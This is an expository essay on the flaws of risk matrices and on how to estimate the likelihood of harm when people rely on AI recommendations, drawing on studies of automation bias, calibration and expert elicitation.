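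The experiment compared the speed of three programs on 81 problem sizes, with ten random versions of each. Within the five-minute limit, the fastest program solved every size with the mean and the product, and 77 with l × s². The experiment did not test whether a hospital would reduce different risks first under each function. In the sample case that Brayé and colleagues print, likelihood and severity run from 1 to 6, so their mean can't exceed 6. The ceilings shown range from 28 to 214, so the mean could hardly affect the result.

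### Numbers that are only labels

The six levels in that method are words with numbers attached, from "ultra residual" (1) to "extremely severe" (6). The scale is ordinal, meaning that the numbers show the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, follows the psychologist S. S. Stevens in holding that ordinal numbers support only comparisons such as "higher than". Multiplication needs a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, where twice the number means twice the amount.

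When risks are ranked by multiplying likelihood by impact, the order can depend on how the assessor numbers the levels. Suppose one risk has likelihood 4 and impact 2, and another has likelihood 2 and impact 3. Their products are 8 and 6, so the first ranks higher. If the assessor numbers the impact levels 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 instead of 1 to 5, the levels stay in the same order, but the products become 8 and 10, so the second risk ranks higher. A five-by-five table has 300 pairs of different cells. In 200 of them, one cell is at least as high as the other on both scales, so no renumbering that keeps the levels in order can reverse their ranking. In the other 100, one cell has the higher likelihood and the other has the higher impact, so their ranking depends on the numbers chosen for the levels.

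A draft standard for the security of industrial control systems, IEC 62443-3-2, multiplied a likelihood from 1 to 5 by an impact from 1 to 5 and converted the result to a required level of security. A "possible" event with a "moderate" impact scored 3 × 3 = 9 and required level 2, which protects against deliberate attackers with simple means. A "likely" event with a "minor" impact scored 4 × 2 = 8 and required only level 1, which protects against casual or unintended misuse. Braband (2017), in *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation*, asks why the draft multiplied the numbers instead of adding them, which would have given 6 for both events. The draft failed its vote, though Braband thinks the main reason was that it fitted badly with the rest of the standard.

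Adding the levels works better than multiplying them if the levels are logarithmic, meaning that each represents the same multiple of the one below. Suppose every level of likelihood and impact is five times the previous one. A risk at likelihood level 5 and impact level 1 then has the same expected loss as a risk at level 3 on both, because 625 × 1 = 25 × 25. Adding the levels gives 6 for both risks, while multiplying them gives 5 for the first and 9 for the second. In 1979, the National Bureau of Standards correctly added the two indices in the exponent of its formula for annual losses.

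Few organisations explain which operation they use to combine likelihood and consequence. A US Army matrix in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) gives likelihood a weight of 0.4 and consequence 0.6. Wall describes the weighted scores as multiplied, but the printed results come from adding them. Adding and multiplying can rank the same two risks differently. In the printed matrix, an "almost certain" event with "negligible" consequences scores 2.6 and a "likely" event with "marginal" consequences scores 2.4, but multiplying the levels gives 5 and 6.

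### How a matrix can reverse two risks

Replacing the numbers with a table of words avoids the bad arithmetic, but the table can still rank risks in the wrong order. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, compared such tables with risks expressed as numbers and found that the tables can rate smaller risks higher than larger ones.

In an invented example, the benefits agency rates two faults in its software by likelihood, as a probability for the coming year, and by impact, on a scale from 0 to 100. It calls a likelihood above 0.5 "high" and an impact above 50 "high". The risk is low if both ratings are low, medium if one is high, and high if both are.

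| Fault | Likelihood | Impact | Rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.45 (low) | 45 (low) | Low | 20.25 |
| Lost records | 0.02 (low) | 55 (high) | Medium | 1.1 |

The matrix ranks the lost records first, although the late payments have 18 times the expected loss. This happens because the agency treats likelihoods of 0.02 and 0.45 as the same, but impacts of 45 and 55 as different.

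The late payments also rank first under the mean and under l × s², so this result does not depend on measuring risk as expected loss. The matrix's order is right only under something close to a worst-case rule, because if the agency raised the impact to a power before multiplying, the power would have to be above 15 to make the lost records the greater risk.

An actual standard can produce a similar reversal. Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under MIL-STD-882C, a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both could get the highest rating for frequency, but the severity of a one-ounce spill is negligible and that of a ten-pound spill is at least marginal. The first leak therefore gets a medium risk rating and the second a high one, even though the first spills more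 fuel.

How often the two-by-two matrix ranks hazards correctly depends on which hazards an organisation has. If likelihood and impact are independent and every value of each is equally common, the matrix gives the same rating to about 37 per cent of pairs of hazards. When it gives two hazards different ratings, the order is right about 92 per cent of the time.

The result is very different if severe harms are rarer than mild ones. Suppose, with both scales now from 0 to 1, that each hazard's likelihood and impact add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.40 and an impact of 0.35 is rated low and has an expected loss of 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.10 and an impact of 0.65 is rated medium but has an expected loss of only 0.065. Under this assumption, every medium hazard has a smaller expected loss than every low one, so the matrix ranks all of these pairs wrongly, while tossing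 a coin would rank half of them correctly. Cox therefore calls matrices potentially "worse than useless" for such hazards. Hazards like these are probably common, since organisations try hardest to prevent the worst harms.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for the problem in real data. They took 12 infections that donated blood can transmit, used prevalence figures mostly from Canadian donors, and rated severity by criteria from Britain's National Health Service. Severe infections were much rarer than mild ones, with a correlation of −0.81. The calculated risks of infections in the low-risk category differed by up to a thousandfold, but none was higher than that of any infection in the medium category. They found such a reversal only when they added hypothetical hazards from a curve fitted to the data.

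Vatanpour and colleagues assigned each severity level a power of ten, from 10 to 100,000, and used those numbers to calculate the "true" risks. The ratings and the calculated risks therefore depend on the same judgements about severity, which makes them more likely to agree. Their agreement is thus weaker evidence than it seems that the ratings rank risks correctly. The reversals are weak evidence too, because they depend on a curve drawn through 12 points.

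### What a consistent matrix looks like

Cox also worked out which matrices avoid the worst mistakes. The blog post Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out his three conditions, which take the product of likelihood and impact as the true risk:

- Weak consistency: every hazard in the top category has a greater expected loss than every hazard in the bottom one.
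- Betweenness: as likelihood and impact rise together, a hazard can't jump from the bottom category to the top without passing through one in between.
- Consistent colouring: as far as a grid allows, cells that contain equal risks get the same rating. Cox enforces this only for the top and bottom categories.

Weak consistency already rules out many tables. On a graph of likelihood against impact, hazards with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a greater impact needs a smaller likelihood to give the same product. The sides of the cells are horizontal or vertical, so if a top cell shared a side with a bottom cell, one of these curves would cross that side. Hazards just above the curve in the bottom cell would have greater expected losses than hazards just below it in the top cell. A top cell also can't be in the row of lowest likelihood or the column of lowest impact,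 because likelihood or impact, and therefore expected loss, can be close to zero there.

Only one pattern meets all three conditions in a three-by-three table with three ratings. The lowest row and column are low, the cell with the highest likelihood and impact is high, and the rest are medium. A four-by-four table also has only one pattern, with four high cells in the corner. Stoneburner and colleagues' 2002 matrix for NIST has the three-by-three pattern, although it came out six years before Cox published his theorem. An article on the petroleum industry in the Journal of Petroleum Technology reports that most of the papers it examined coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

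The permitted pattern can rank two risks in the wrong order. With three equal bands on each scale, a 32 per cent chance of a near-maximum harm of 0.95 gets a low rating because its likelihood is in the lowest band. A 35 per cent chance of a harm of 0.35 gets a medium rating, although its expected loss is only 0.12, compared with 0.30 for the first risk. Few agencies would call the first risk low anyway. Cox's conditions guarantee the correct order only when one risk is in the top category and the other is in the bottom. If hazards are spread evenly, such pairs make up about 12 per cent of all pairs in this table. Cox estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs. This is the share for which a user can be certain of the order, and a matrix may happen to rank a much larger share correctly.

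### Reading the words and filling in the table

All of these calculations depend on the assessor putting each hazard in the correct cell, which is doubtful when the cells have names like "unlikely". In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw such estimates, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from about 20 to 80 per cent.

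In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) tested how people in 24 countries understood the likelihood words in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports. The panel defines "very likely", for example, as a probability above 90 per cent. Readers gave figures closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, but came closer to its definitions when the numerical range appeared beside the words. Defining likelihood words in an appendix, where assessors seldom look, may therefore do little good.

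Choosing better words is also difficult. *Risk Assessment Matrices for Workplace Hazards* (Jensen, Bird and Nichols, 2022) surveyed people with experience in workplace safety. It largely confirmed an earlier set of recommended headings for severity, likelihood and exposure, but recommended improvements to the terms for probability.

Even when a scale's levels are defined numerically, a value can fall between two of them. In one of Krisper's examples, a car leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane leaks 100 litres every half year. The frequency scale is yearly (1), monthly (2), weekly (3) and daily (4). The car has an impact of 2 and a frequency of 3, which multiply to a score of 6. The plane has an impact of 4, but its frequency of twice a year falls between yearly and monthly. The plane scores 8 and ranks above the car if the assessor rounds up. If she rounds down, it scores 4 and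 ranks below the car, even though it leaks 200 litres a year and the car leaks 26.

Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied ratings of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings still varied widely after the assessors had time to learn and reflect. Ball and Watt attribute the differences largely to the assessors' beliefs and worldviews. If they are right, clearer definitions will remove only part of the disagreement. Two caseworkers may agree that a system wrongly flags 600 claimants a year and still disagree about whether that is a "serious" harm or a normal consequence of preventing fraud.

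Readers also have to understand a completed matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people in Britain, who saw flood risks with five levels of likelihood and impact. In the first, 1,426 people saw either one of three matrices or a short text, and answered 18 questions that involved comparing risks. Those with a standard matrix got 7.6 right on average and those with the text got 7.2, a difference small enough to be chance.

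The second experiment, with 1,273 people, changed the labels. Each level was five times the one below, but some participants saw the labels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average score was 7.6 with the first set and 10.4 with the second. A fall from level 5 to level 4 is a fall from 625 to 125, and a fall from level 3 to level 1 is a fall from 25 to 1, but the labels 1 to 5 make the second fall look twice as large as the first.

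These participants were members of the public, so professional risk managers might do better. But according to a leaflet from Cambridge's Winton Centre, where the researchers worked, people preferred to move a risk from one colour to another even when the numbers didn't justify it, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do so. A manager who wants a visible result might similarly spend money moving a risk from just inside the red to just inside the yellow, when the same money could have halved a larger risk that would have stayed red.

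### What the repairs fix

Defenders of matrices accept many of these faults and propose repairs, such as using logarithmic bands and adding the levels. If each band covers a factor of ten, two hazards with the same total can differ in expected loss by up to a factor of 100. A hazard with a total one point lower can still have the greater expected loss, but by less than a factor of ten. If the totals differ by two or more, the hazard with the higher total always has the greater expected loss. With linear bands, these errors have no such limit, because the lowest band extends down to zero. However, people read logarithmic scales badly. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 93 per cent correctly interpreted graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56 per cent did so for graphs with logarithmic scales.

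| Repair | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic bands, with levels added | Limits how wrong the order can be | Ties between quite different risks |
| Cox's pattern of ratings | Top-rated risks always exceed bottom-rated ones | Reversals that involve the middle category |
| Numerical ranges beside the words | Some of the disagreement about what "unlikely" means | Disagreement about evidence and values |
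| Labels such as 1, 5, 25 | Some misreading of the distances between levels | Many wrong answers, even so |
| Numerical estimates instead of levels | Rounding and ties | Errors in the estimates themselves |

Another defence is that a matrix is only a way to start a discussion. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, says that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. Vatanpour and colleagues want organisations to keep matrices, as long as the results inform decisions without dictating them. Using a matrix this way is sensible if somebody later examines the low-rated risks more carefully. But if the agency in the earlier example uses the matrix to decide which risks to drop, nobody will return to the late payments.

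Krisper would replace matrices with numerical ranges and simulations. The main objection is that the numbers may be no better founded than the words they replace. Deliberate attacks, for example, have no stable rate, and Braband notes that safety authorities find subjective probabilities hard to accept. If an assessor's estimates are often wrong by a factor of 100, avoiding a reversal by a factor of 18 won't help much. But if her estimates are usually right to within a factor of two or three, using a matrix loses some of what she knows. Ranges can also overlap, which lets the manager see that the order is uncertain.

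A risk ranking based on accurate numbers can still be wrong if "likelihood" means an average frequency, as Cox argues in *Some limitations of frequency as a component of risk*. Suppose one model of passport reader always fails after ten years. Another has a 50 per cent chance of failing on its first day and otherwise fails after 30 years, so it lasts 15 years on average. The second model fails less often in the long run, but if an agency needs a reader for only five years, the second has a 50 per cent chance of failing in that time and the first has none.

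The right order also depends on how the agency will use it. Suppose one fault costs $100,000 a year, and spending $90,000 a year would halve that loss. A second fault costs $20,000 a year, and $1,000 would prevent it. The first is the greater risk by any sensible function, but spending money on it loses $40,000 a year, while fixing the second saves $19,000. Cox argues for this reason that a matrix's categories can't be the basis for allocating money. A perfect ranking by expected loss would have the same problem, because it would put the first fault ahead of the second.

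### A fair comparison of methods

Mathematics can show which mistakes a matrix allows, but testing is needed to learn how many of them people make in practice. An agency with many local offices could give assessors the same records of past errors and randomly assign them to use a linear matrix, a logarithmic matrix with added levels, or numerical ranges. Each assessor would rank the same 50 faults, such as late payments and wrong flags, and divide the same budget among remedies. The agency would set the cost of each harm beforehand so that no one could adjust the costs to favour a method.

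After a year, the agency could compare the rankings with the losses that occurred, and the budgets with the losses each remedy prevented in offices that had adopted it. It would also record how much assessors using the same method disagreed and how long they took. If the matrix users chose almost the same remedies as the others in a tenth of the time, Cox's reversals would matter little for that agency. If they repeatedly failed to fund cheap remedies for frequent harms, the argument for using the matrix because it is convenient and helps discussion would look weak.

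Such a trial would work only for faults common enough to show up within a year. A fault that occurs once in a century would probably not occur during the trial, whether the assessors had rated it high or low.

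## Whether the likelihood of harm can be known

Replacing a risk matrix with numbers helps only if the numbers are roughly right, and likelihood is hard to estimate when a person decides whether to follow the software. An engineer can run a face-matching program on a million photographs and count its errors. She can't test a border officer this way, because the officer gets tired, learns from experience and may behave differently when watched. An assessor can still divide the likelihood of harm into steps, measure some of them and set bounds on others.

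### From an error to a harm

For a wrong recommendation to do harm, the software has to make the error, the operator has to accept it, and everyone else has to miss it until it is too late. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, a the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept, and c the share of accepted errors that someone catches in time. Then

P(harm) = e × a × (1 − c)

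Suppose 5 per cent of recommendations are wrong and later reviews catch half of the errors that operators accept. If operators accept 80 per cent of wrong recommendations, harm occurs in 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2 per cent of cases. If they accept 40 per cent, the likelihood of harm halves to 1 per cent, even though the software is the same.

An assessor who knows nothing about the operators can still use the formula. Even if the operators accept every error, harm follows in at most 2.5 per cent of cases. If the agency can tolerate that rate, it doesn't need to study the operators first.

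When the likelihood of harm is estimated by multiplying the failure rates of successive steps, each rate has to come from the cases that reach that step. Suppose a benefits agency wrongly flags 5 per cent of cases. Half of these errors are obvious, such as a flag on the wrong person's file, and half are subtle. Caseworkers accept 10 per cent of the obvious errors and 90 per cent of the subtle ones, and reviewers tested on an even mix of both miss them at the same rates. Caseworkers and reviewers therefore each let through half the errors on average, and multiplying those averages suggests that harm follows in 1.25 per cent of cases. The true figure is 2.05 per cent, because most of the errors that caseworkers accept are subtle ones, which reviewers usually miss too.

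Operators can also do harm by rejecting correct recommendations. Suppose an on-screen warning reduces the share of errors that operators accept from 80 to 40 per cent, but raises the share of correct recommendations they reject from 2 to 10 per cent. Accepted errors then cause harm in 1 per cent of all cases instead of 2, while wrong rejections rise from 1.9 to 9.5 per cent of all cases. If nobody reverses the wrong rejections, the warning is worthwhile only if the harm from an accepted error is more than 7.6 times as bad as a wrong rejection.

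### How often people accept errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20 per cent correctly, moderately experienced radiologists 25 per cent and very experienced radiologists 46 per cent.

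Experience protected readers more fully in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain. When the software marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent, while the share for very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. Each group supplied only 30 of these readings, too few to show that an agency's senior staff would be immune.

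Acceptance also depends on the kind of error. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers examined 60 cases without help and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. Where the tool had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71 per cent without the tool to 39 per cent with it. Where the tool had raised a false alarm, they did better with it, correctly clearing 39 per cent of cases instead of 21. They often dismissed wrong marks, but they looked less closely when there was no mark.

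A border agency may therefore need two values of a, because an officer will look at the traveller again after a false "no match" but has no reason to after a false "match". If officers behave like these readers, they will accept more of the false matches, which let impostors in.

Errors in a language model's recommendations can also mislead doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial, run from June to August 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5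 per cent for the others.

That difference is an average over all six cases. If it came entirely from the three cases with errors, the drop in those cases was about 29 percentage points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, see a language model's answer with its sources, and answer again. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent over 736 decisions. But when a physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer about 35 per cent of the time.

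In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists reviewed 200 examinations after researchers had secretly shifted 30 per cent of the software's ratings by one category. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged tissue samples with and without time pressure.

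| Study | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Wrong recommendations that people followed | 58% to 64%, depending on the display |
| AuntMinnieEurope | Altered ratings that radiologists followed when they saw the rating first | 36% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Correct answers that physicians gave up after wrong advice | 35% |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Assessments in which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement | 7% |

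The 7 per cent figure looks reassuring mainly because it is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the advice was right. An assessor who used it as the value of a would count the rarity of errors twice, once in e and again in a.

Some of this acceptance is coincidence, so *From Text to Trust* (2025) worked out how often people who never saw a model's wrong recommendations would have agreed with them anyway. Why the operator agreed doesn't affect the likelihood of harm, but it matters to an agency that wants to know how much harm the software adds, because the operator would have made some of the same mistakes without it. NIST lists this as a gap in its AI framework. It says risk management needs "some form of baseline metrics" for systems that support or replace people, and that these are hard to standardise because AI systems carry out different tasks from humans and perform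 them differently.

The baseline also has to include human advisers. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or an expert. In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong mark. When the mark was too harsh, the experts' corrected mark was 22 per cent further from the true one if the original was labelled as AI's, but the label made no clear difference when the mark was too lenient.

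### Correct advice that people reject

In the skin-disease study, physicians who were wrong kept their own answer in 61 of the 171 cases where the model was right. In ordinary workplaces, people may reject some AI advice out of pride or fear of looking lazy. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers followed about 14 per cent fewer AI recommendations when a human-resources evaluator could see how much they relied on them. A border agency that monitors how often its officers agree with the software could therefore change how often they agree.

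In the used-car experiment, some participants saw only the system's final recommendation, while others also saw what it had concluded from the photographs and from the car's specifications. The extra information made people follow more of the correct advice but also more of the wrong advice, so an assessor needs to consider both cases.

| Per 100 decisions | Final recommendation only | Fuller display |
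|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 14.5 | 16.1 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 22.7 | 19.0 |
| All mistakes | 37.2 | 35.0 |

The fuller display led to slightly fewer mistakes, though the difference could be due to chance. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice are equally bad, the fuller display is the better choice. If accepting wrong advice is more than about 2.4 times as bad, the fuller display has the higher expected loss, which a manager who measured only accuracy would miss.

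The largest summary of such experiments, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), doesn't separate the two branches. For it, AI agents searched for, read and combined studies of people working with generative AI. The October run covered 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. People with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone, so the average person with AI would outperform roughly 70 per cent of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

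This is good evidence that people fail to follow AI selectively enough, either because they accept its errors or because they reject its correct answers. An assessor can't tell from it which of the two is happening, and so can't use it to set a value for *a*. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and an average across tasks as different as essay writing and medical diagnosis is a weak basis for predicting what caseworkers will do.

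### What raises acceptance

The evidence that workload makes people more likely to accept wrong advice is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure didn't change how often wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, though the resulting errors were larger. The effort of correcting an error seems to matter more directly. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) found that people accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to type in a corrected value. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, with sceptics catching more errors. A benefits agency might therefore reduce the value of a by letting reviewers reject a suggestion without typing in a correction, or by choosing reviewers who are sceptical of AI.

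People also accept more errors when something seems to confirm them. Physicians in the skin-disease study gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the model's wrong one, but in 2 of 25 cases when they thought none did. The study did not randomise whether physicians saw a source as supportive, so some may have judged it supportive because they already found the answer convincing. The used-car experiment did randomise the display. Participants overrode 25 per cent of wrong recommendations when they could see that the conclusions from photographs and specifications agreed, and 37.5 per cent when they couldn't. The agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, because the researchers had made the advice right equally often whether or not the two conclusions agreed.

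The software's manner can have a similar effect. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested software financial advisers with different human-like features on 1,256 people. Those who found the adviser more human tended to trust it more and so saw less risk in following its advice, though its manner did not change the actual likelihood of a loss. People who knew a lot about finance could have the opposite reaction.

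People may also miss errors more often when errors are rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment in which researchers added known cancers to the ordinary work of a 14-radiologist practice, raising the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. No radiologist reported noticing. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers in this work than in a laboratory test where cancer was common. If rare software errors are like rare cancers, operators will overlook a larger share of them as the software improves. An agency that halves its error rate might then see harm fall by less than half. However, this is an analogy, and Beck and colleagues found that the accuracy of an AI's early suggestions had no meaningful effect on how well people caught its later errors.

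### Which remedies worked

Explanations are a popular remedy, but their results are inconsistent. In the study of altered mammogram ratings, acceptance of errors fell from 36 to 18 per cent when radiologists saw coloured maps of the areas behind each rating. But they saw these maps in the last of three rounds with the same examinations, so practice may account for part of the improvement. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased advice. In the used-car experiment, written explanations did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

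One possible reason is that an explanation helps only when it directs people to something they can check. A map on a mammogram points to a patch of tissue the radiologist can inspect. A paragraph on why a car is fairly priced describes the software's reasoning but adds no evidence about the car.

Better displays can create false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, built a clearer interface for reviewing the work of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks in several steps. People who used it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left hidden defects. They often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread signs of a problem. An agency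 therefore can't estimate c by asking reviewers how sure they are.

Changing the order of work looks more promising. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found that people missed fewer rare targets when they searched an image before seeing the computer's marks, without raising more false alarms. Ma and colleagues' method compares the person's chance of being right with the model's. In a test with 293 people predicting incomes, it helped them rely on the model more appropriately, especially when the model was wrong.

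Training may work best by changing what people ask the software to do. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that training led judges to use an AI system more for editing and summaries and less for broad legal questions, where it was more likely to invent things. That lowers e rather than a. A course didn't make the 44 doctors in the trial immune to AI errors, but all of them had taken it, so it is unknown whether they would have done worse without it.

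### Stated confidence and actual accuracy

An operator who follows the acceptance rule needs to know the probability that each recommendation is right. If the software gives a confidence figure, an agency can test it by grouping past recommendations by that figure and counting how many in each group were right. Suppose the software gave 95 per cent confidence for 10,000 recommendations and 9,000 were right. That is 1,000 errors, when 95 per cent confidence implies 500. Officers who accept everything at 95 per cent or above will let through twice as many errors as they expect.

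Software can be calibrated on average, with its average confidence equal to its overall accuracy, while assigning too much confidence to hard cases and too little to easy ones. The likelihood of harm depends mostly on errors made with high confidence, because operators accept those.

Chanda and colleagues (2026) measured a related signal, whether a model's sources support its answer. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions. When most of them thought that at least one source supported the answer, the model was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise. However, about 11 of the model's 24 errors still came with a source that appeared to support the answer. The study tested Llama 4 Scout, which newer models have since overtaken. A better model would make fewer errors, but the agency would still need to count how many came with convincing sources.

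### From the laboratory to ordinary use

A system's error rate in use can differ from its rate in testing for several reasons, one of which is that the cases are new. Without access to outside sources, GPT-5 correctly answered 92.7 per cent of the skin-disease questions from existing benchmarks, but only 77.1 per cent of those that Chanda and colleagues based on case reports published after its training. The newer questions also required written answers instead of a choice from a list, so novelty explains only part of the drop.

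The likelihood of harm is also hard to know because the share of alerts that are false depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is among the patients. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88 per cent of its alerts were false. The published error rates imply that about 7 per cent of the patients had sepsis. In a test where half of the patients had it, the same error rates would have made only about a third of the alerts false. Individual doctors couldn't easily discover the problem, because each saw one alert at a time.

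The operators' figures also change. Dratsch and colleagues' readers got a wrong suggestion in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than Sánchez expects of a deployed system, and nobody's health depended on their answers. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that cancer was so common in the test that its second readers may have been more alert, and corrected more errors, than in routine screening. An agency that took c from such a study would probably underestimate the harm.

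People who work with AI may also lose the skill they need to check it. At four Polish centres, endoscopists working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of examinations done without it afterwards. The study, which Sánchez reviews, compared two three-month periods and did not randomise anyone, so a change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop.

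With enough cases, researchers can compare outcomes directly instead of estimating each step. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. According to Sánchez, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the radiologists had missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This result includes the effects of the software's errors, the radiologists' acceptance of them and whatever anyone caught later, so it is much better evidence about screening than any figure calculated by multiplying laboratory results.

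Even so, the ratio between those two rates could plausibly lie between 0.65 and 1.18, which means the number of such cancers could have fallen by about a third or risen by nearly a fifth. The range is this wide even though the trial included more than 100,000 women and the harm occurred more than once per 1,000 of them. For a harm that happens once in a million cases, no agency could run a large enough trial.

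### Events without a record

When there are no records, an assessor can ask experts to estimate the likelihood. In a structured elicitation, she first defines the event exactly, for example "the flagging software wrongly stops at least 10,000 payments in one day during 2027". Each expert privately gives a low, a middle and a high estimate and explains why. The experts then read one another's reasons and may revise their figures. The assessor combines the results, sometimes giving more weight to experts who did well on test questions with known answers, because people's ranges are usually too narrow and an expert's confidence is a poor guide to her accuracy.

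Careful procedure doesn't guarantee agreement about likelihood. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After months of debate, the median estimate was 3 per cent among subject experts and 0.38 per cent among generalist forecasters with strong records. These medians differed by a factor of eight even though the two groups had largely the same arguments available.

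Quantitative models of AI risk, such as Wisakanto and colleagues' 2025 method, divide such an event into steps, like the chain from error to harm. Uncertainty grows as a model adds steps. Suppose a pathway has four steps, and experts are 90 per cent sure that each step's probability lies within a range whose top is ten times its bottom. If their errors are independent, they will tend to partly cancel, and the 90 per cent range for the whole pathway will span a factor of about 100. If the experts share a mistaken assumption that pushes every estimate in the same direction, the range could span a factor of 10,000.

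A model can still be useful when its inputs are uncertain, because the assessor can vary them and see what changes. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that flags errors in American food benefits for people to correct. It assumes that the software flags 80 per cent of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80 per cent of those, which removes 64 per cent of the detectable errors. If either rate falls to 60 per cent, the share removed falls to 48 per cent. In either case, 17 jurisdictions would reach the target for payment errors by reviewing only what the software flags. If jurisdictions also kept up their ordinary reviews, 25 would reach it with the weaker software and 24 with the weaker reviewers. An official therefore doesn't need to know exactly how good the reviewers are to conclude that the ordinary reviews are worth keeping.

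### Whether such numbers mislead

Critics can reasonably object that expressing a guess as a precise number makes it look more reliable. A minister who reads "0.4 per cent" may not learn that it came from six people whose estimates ranged from 0.01 to 10 per cent. NIST's framework also warns that measurements can be oversimplified, gamed or relied on in unexpected ways.

The usual reply is that any decision implies an estimate of likelihood. Suppose launching the benefits software would save $1 million a year, but a fault that stopped every payment would cost $50 million. An agency that launches it to reduce its expected losses acts as if the yearly chance of that fault is below 2 per cent. If the agency refuses to write a figure down, it still makes this assumption, but others will find it harder to challenge.

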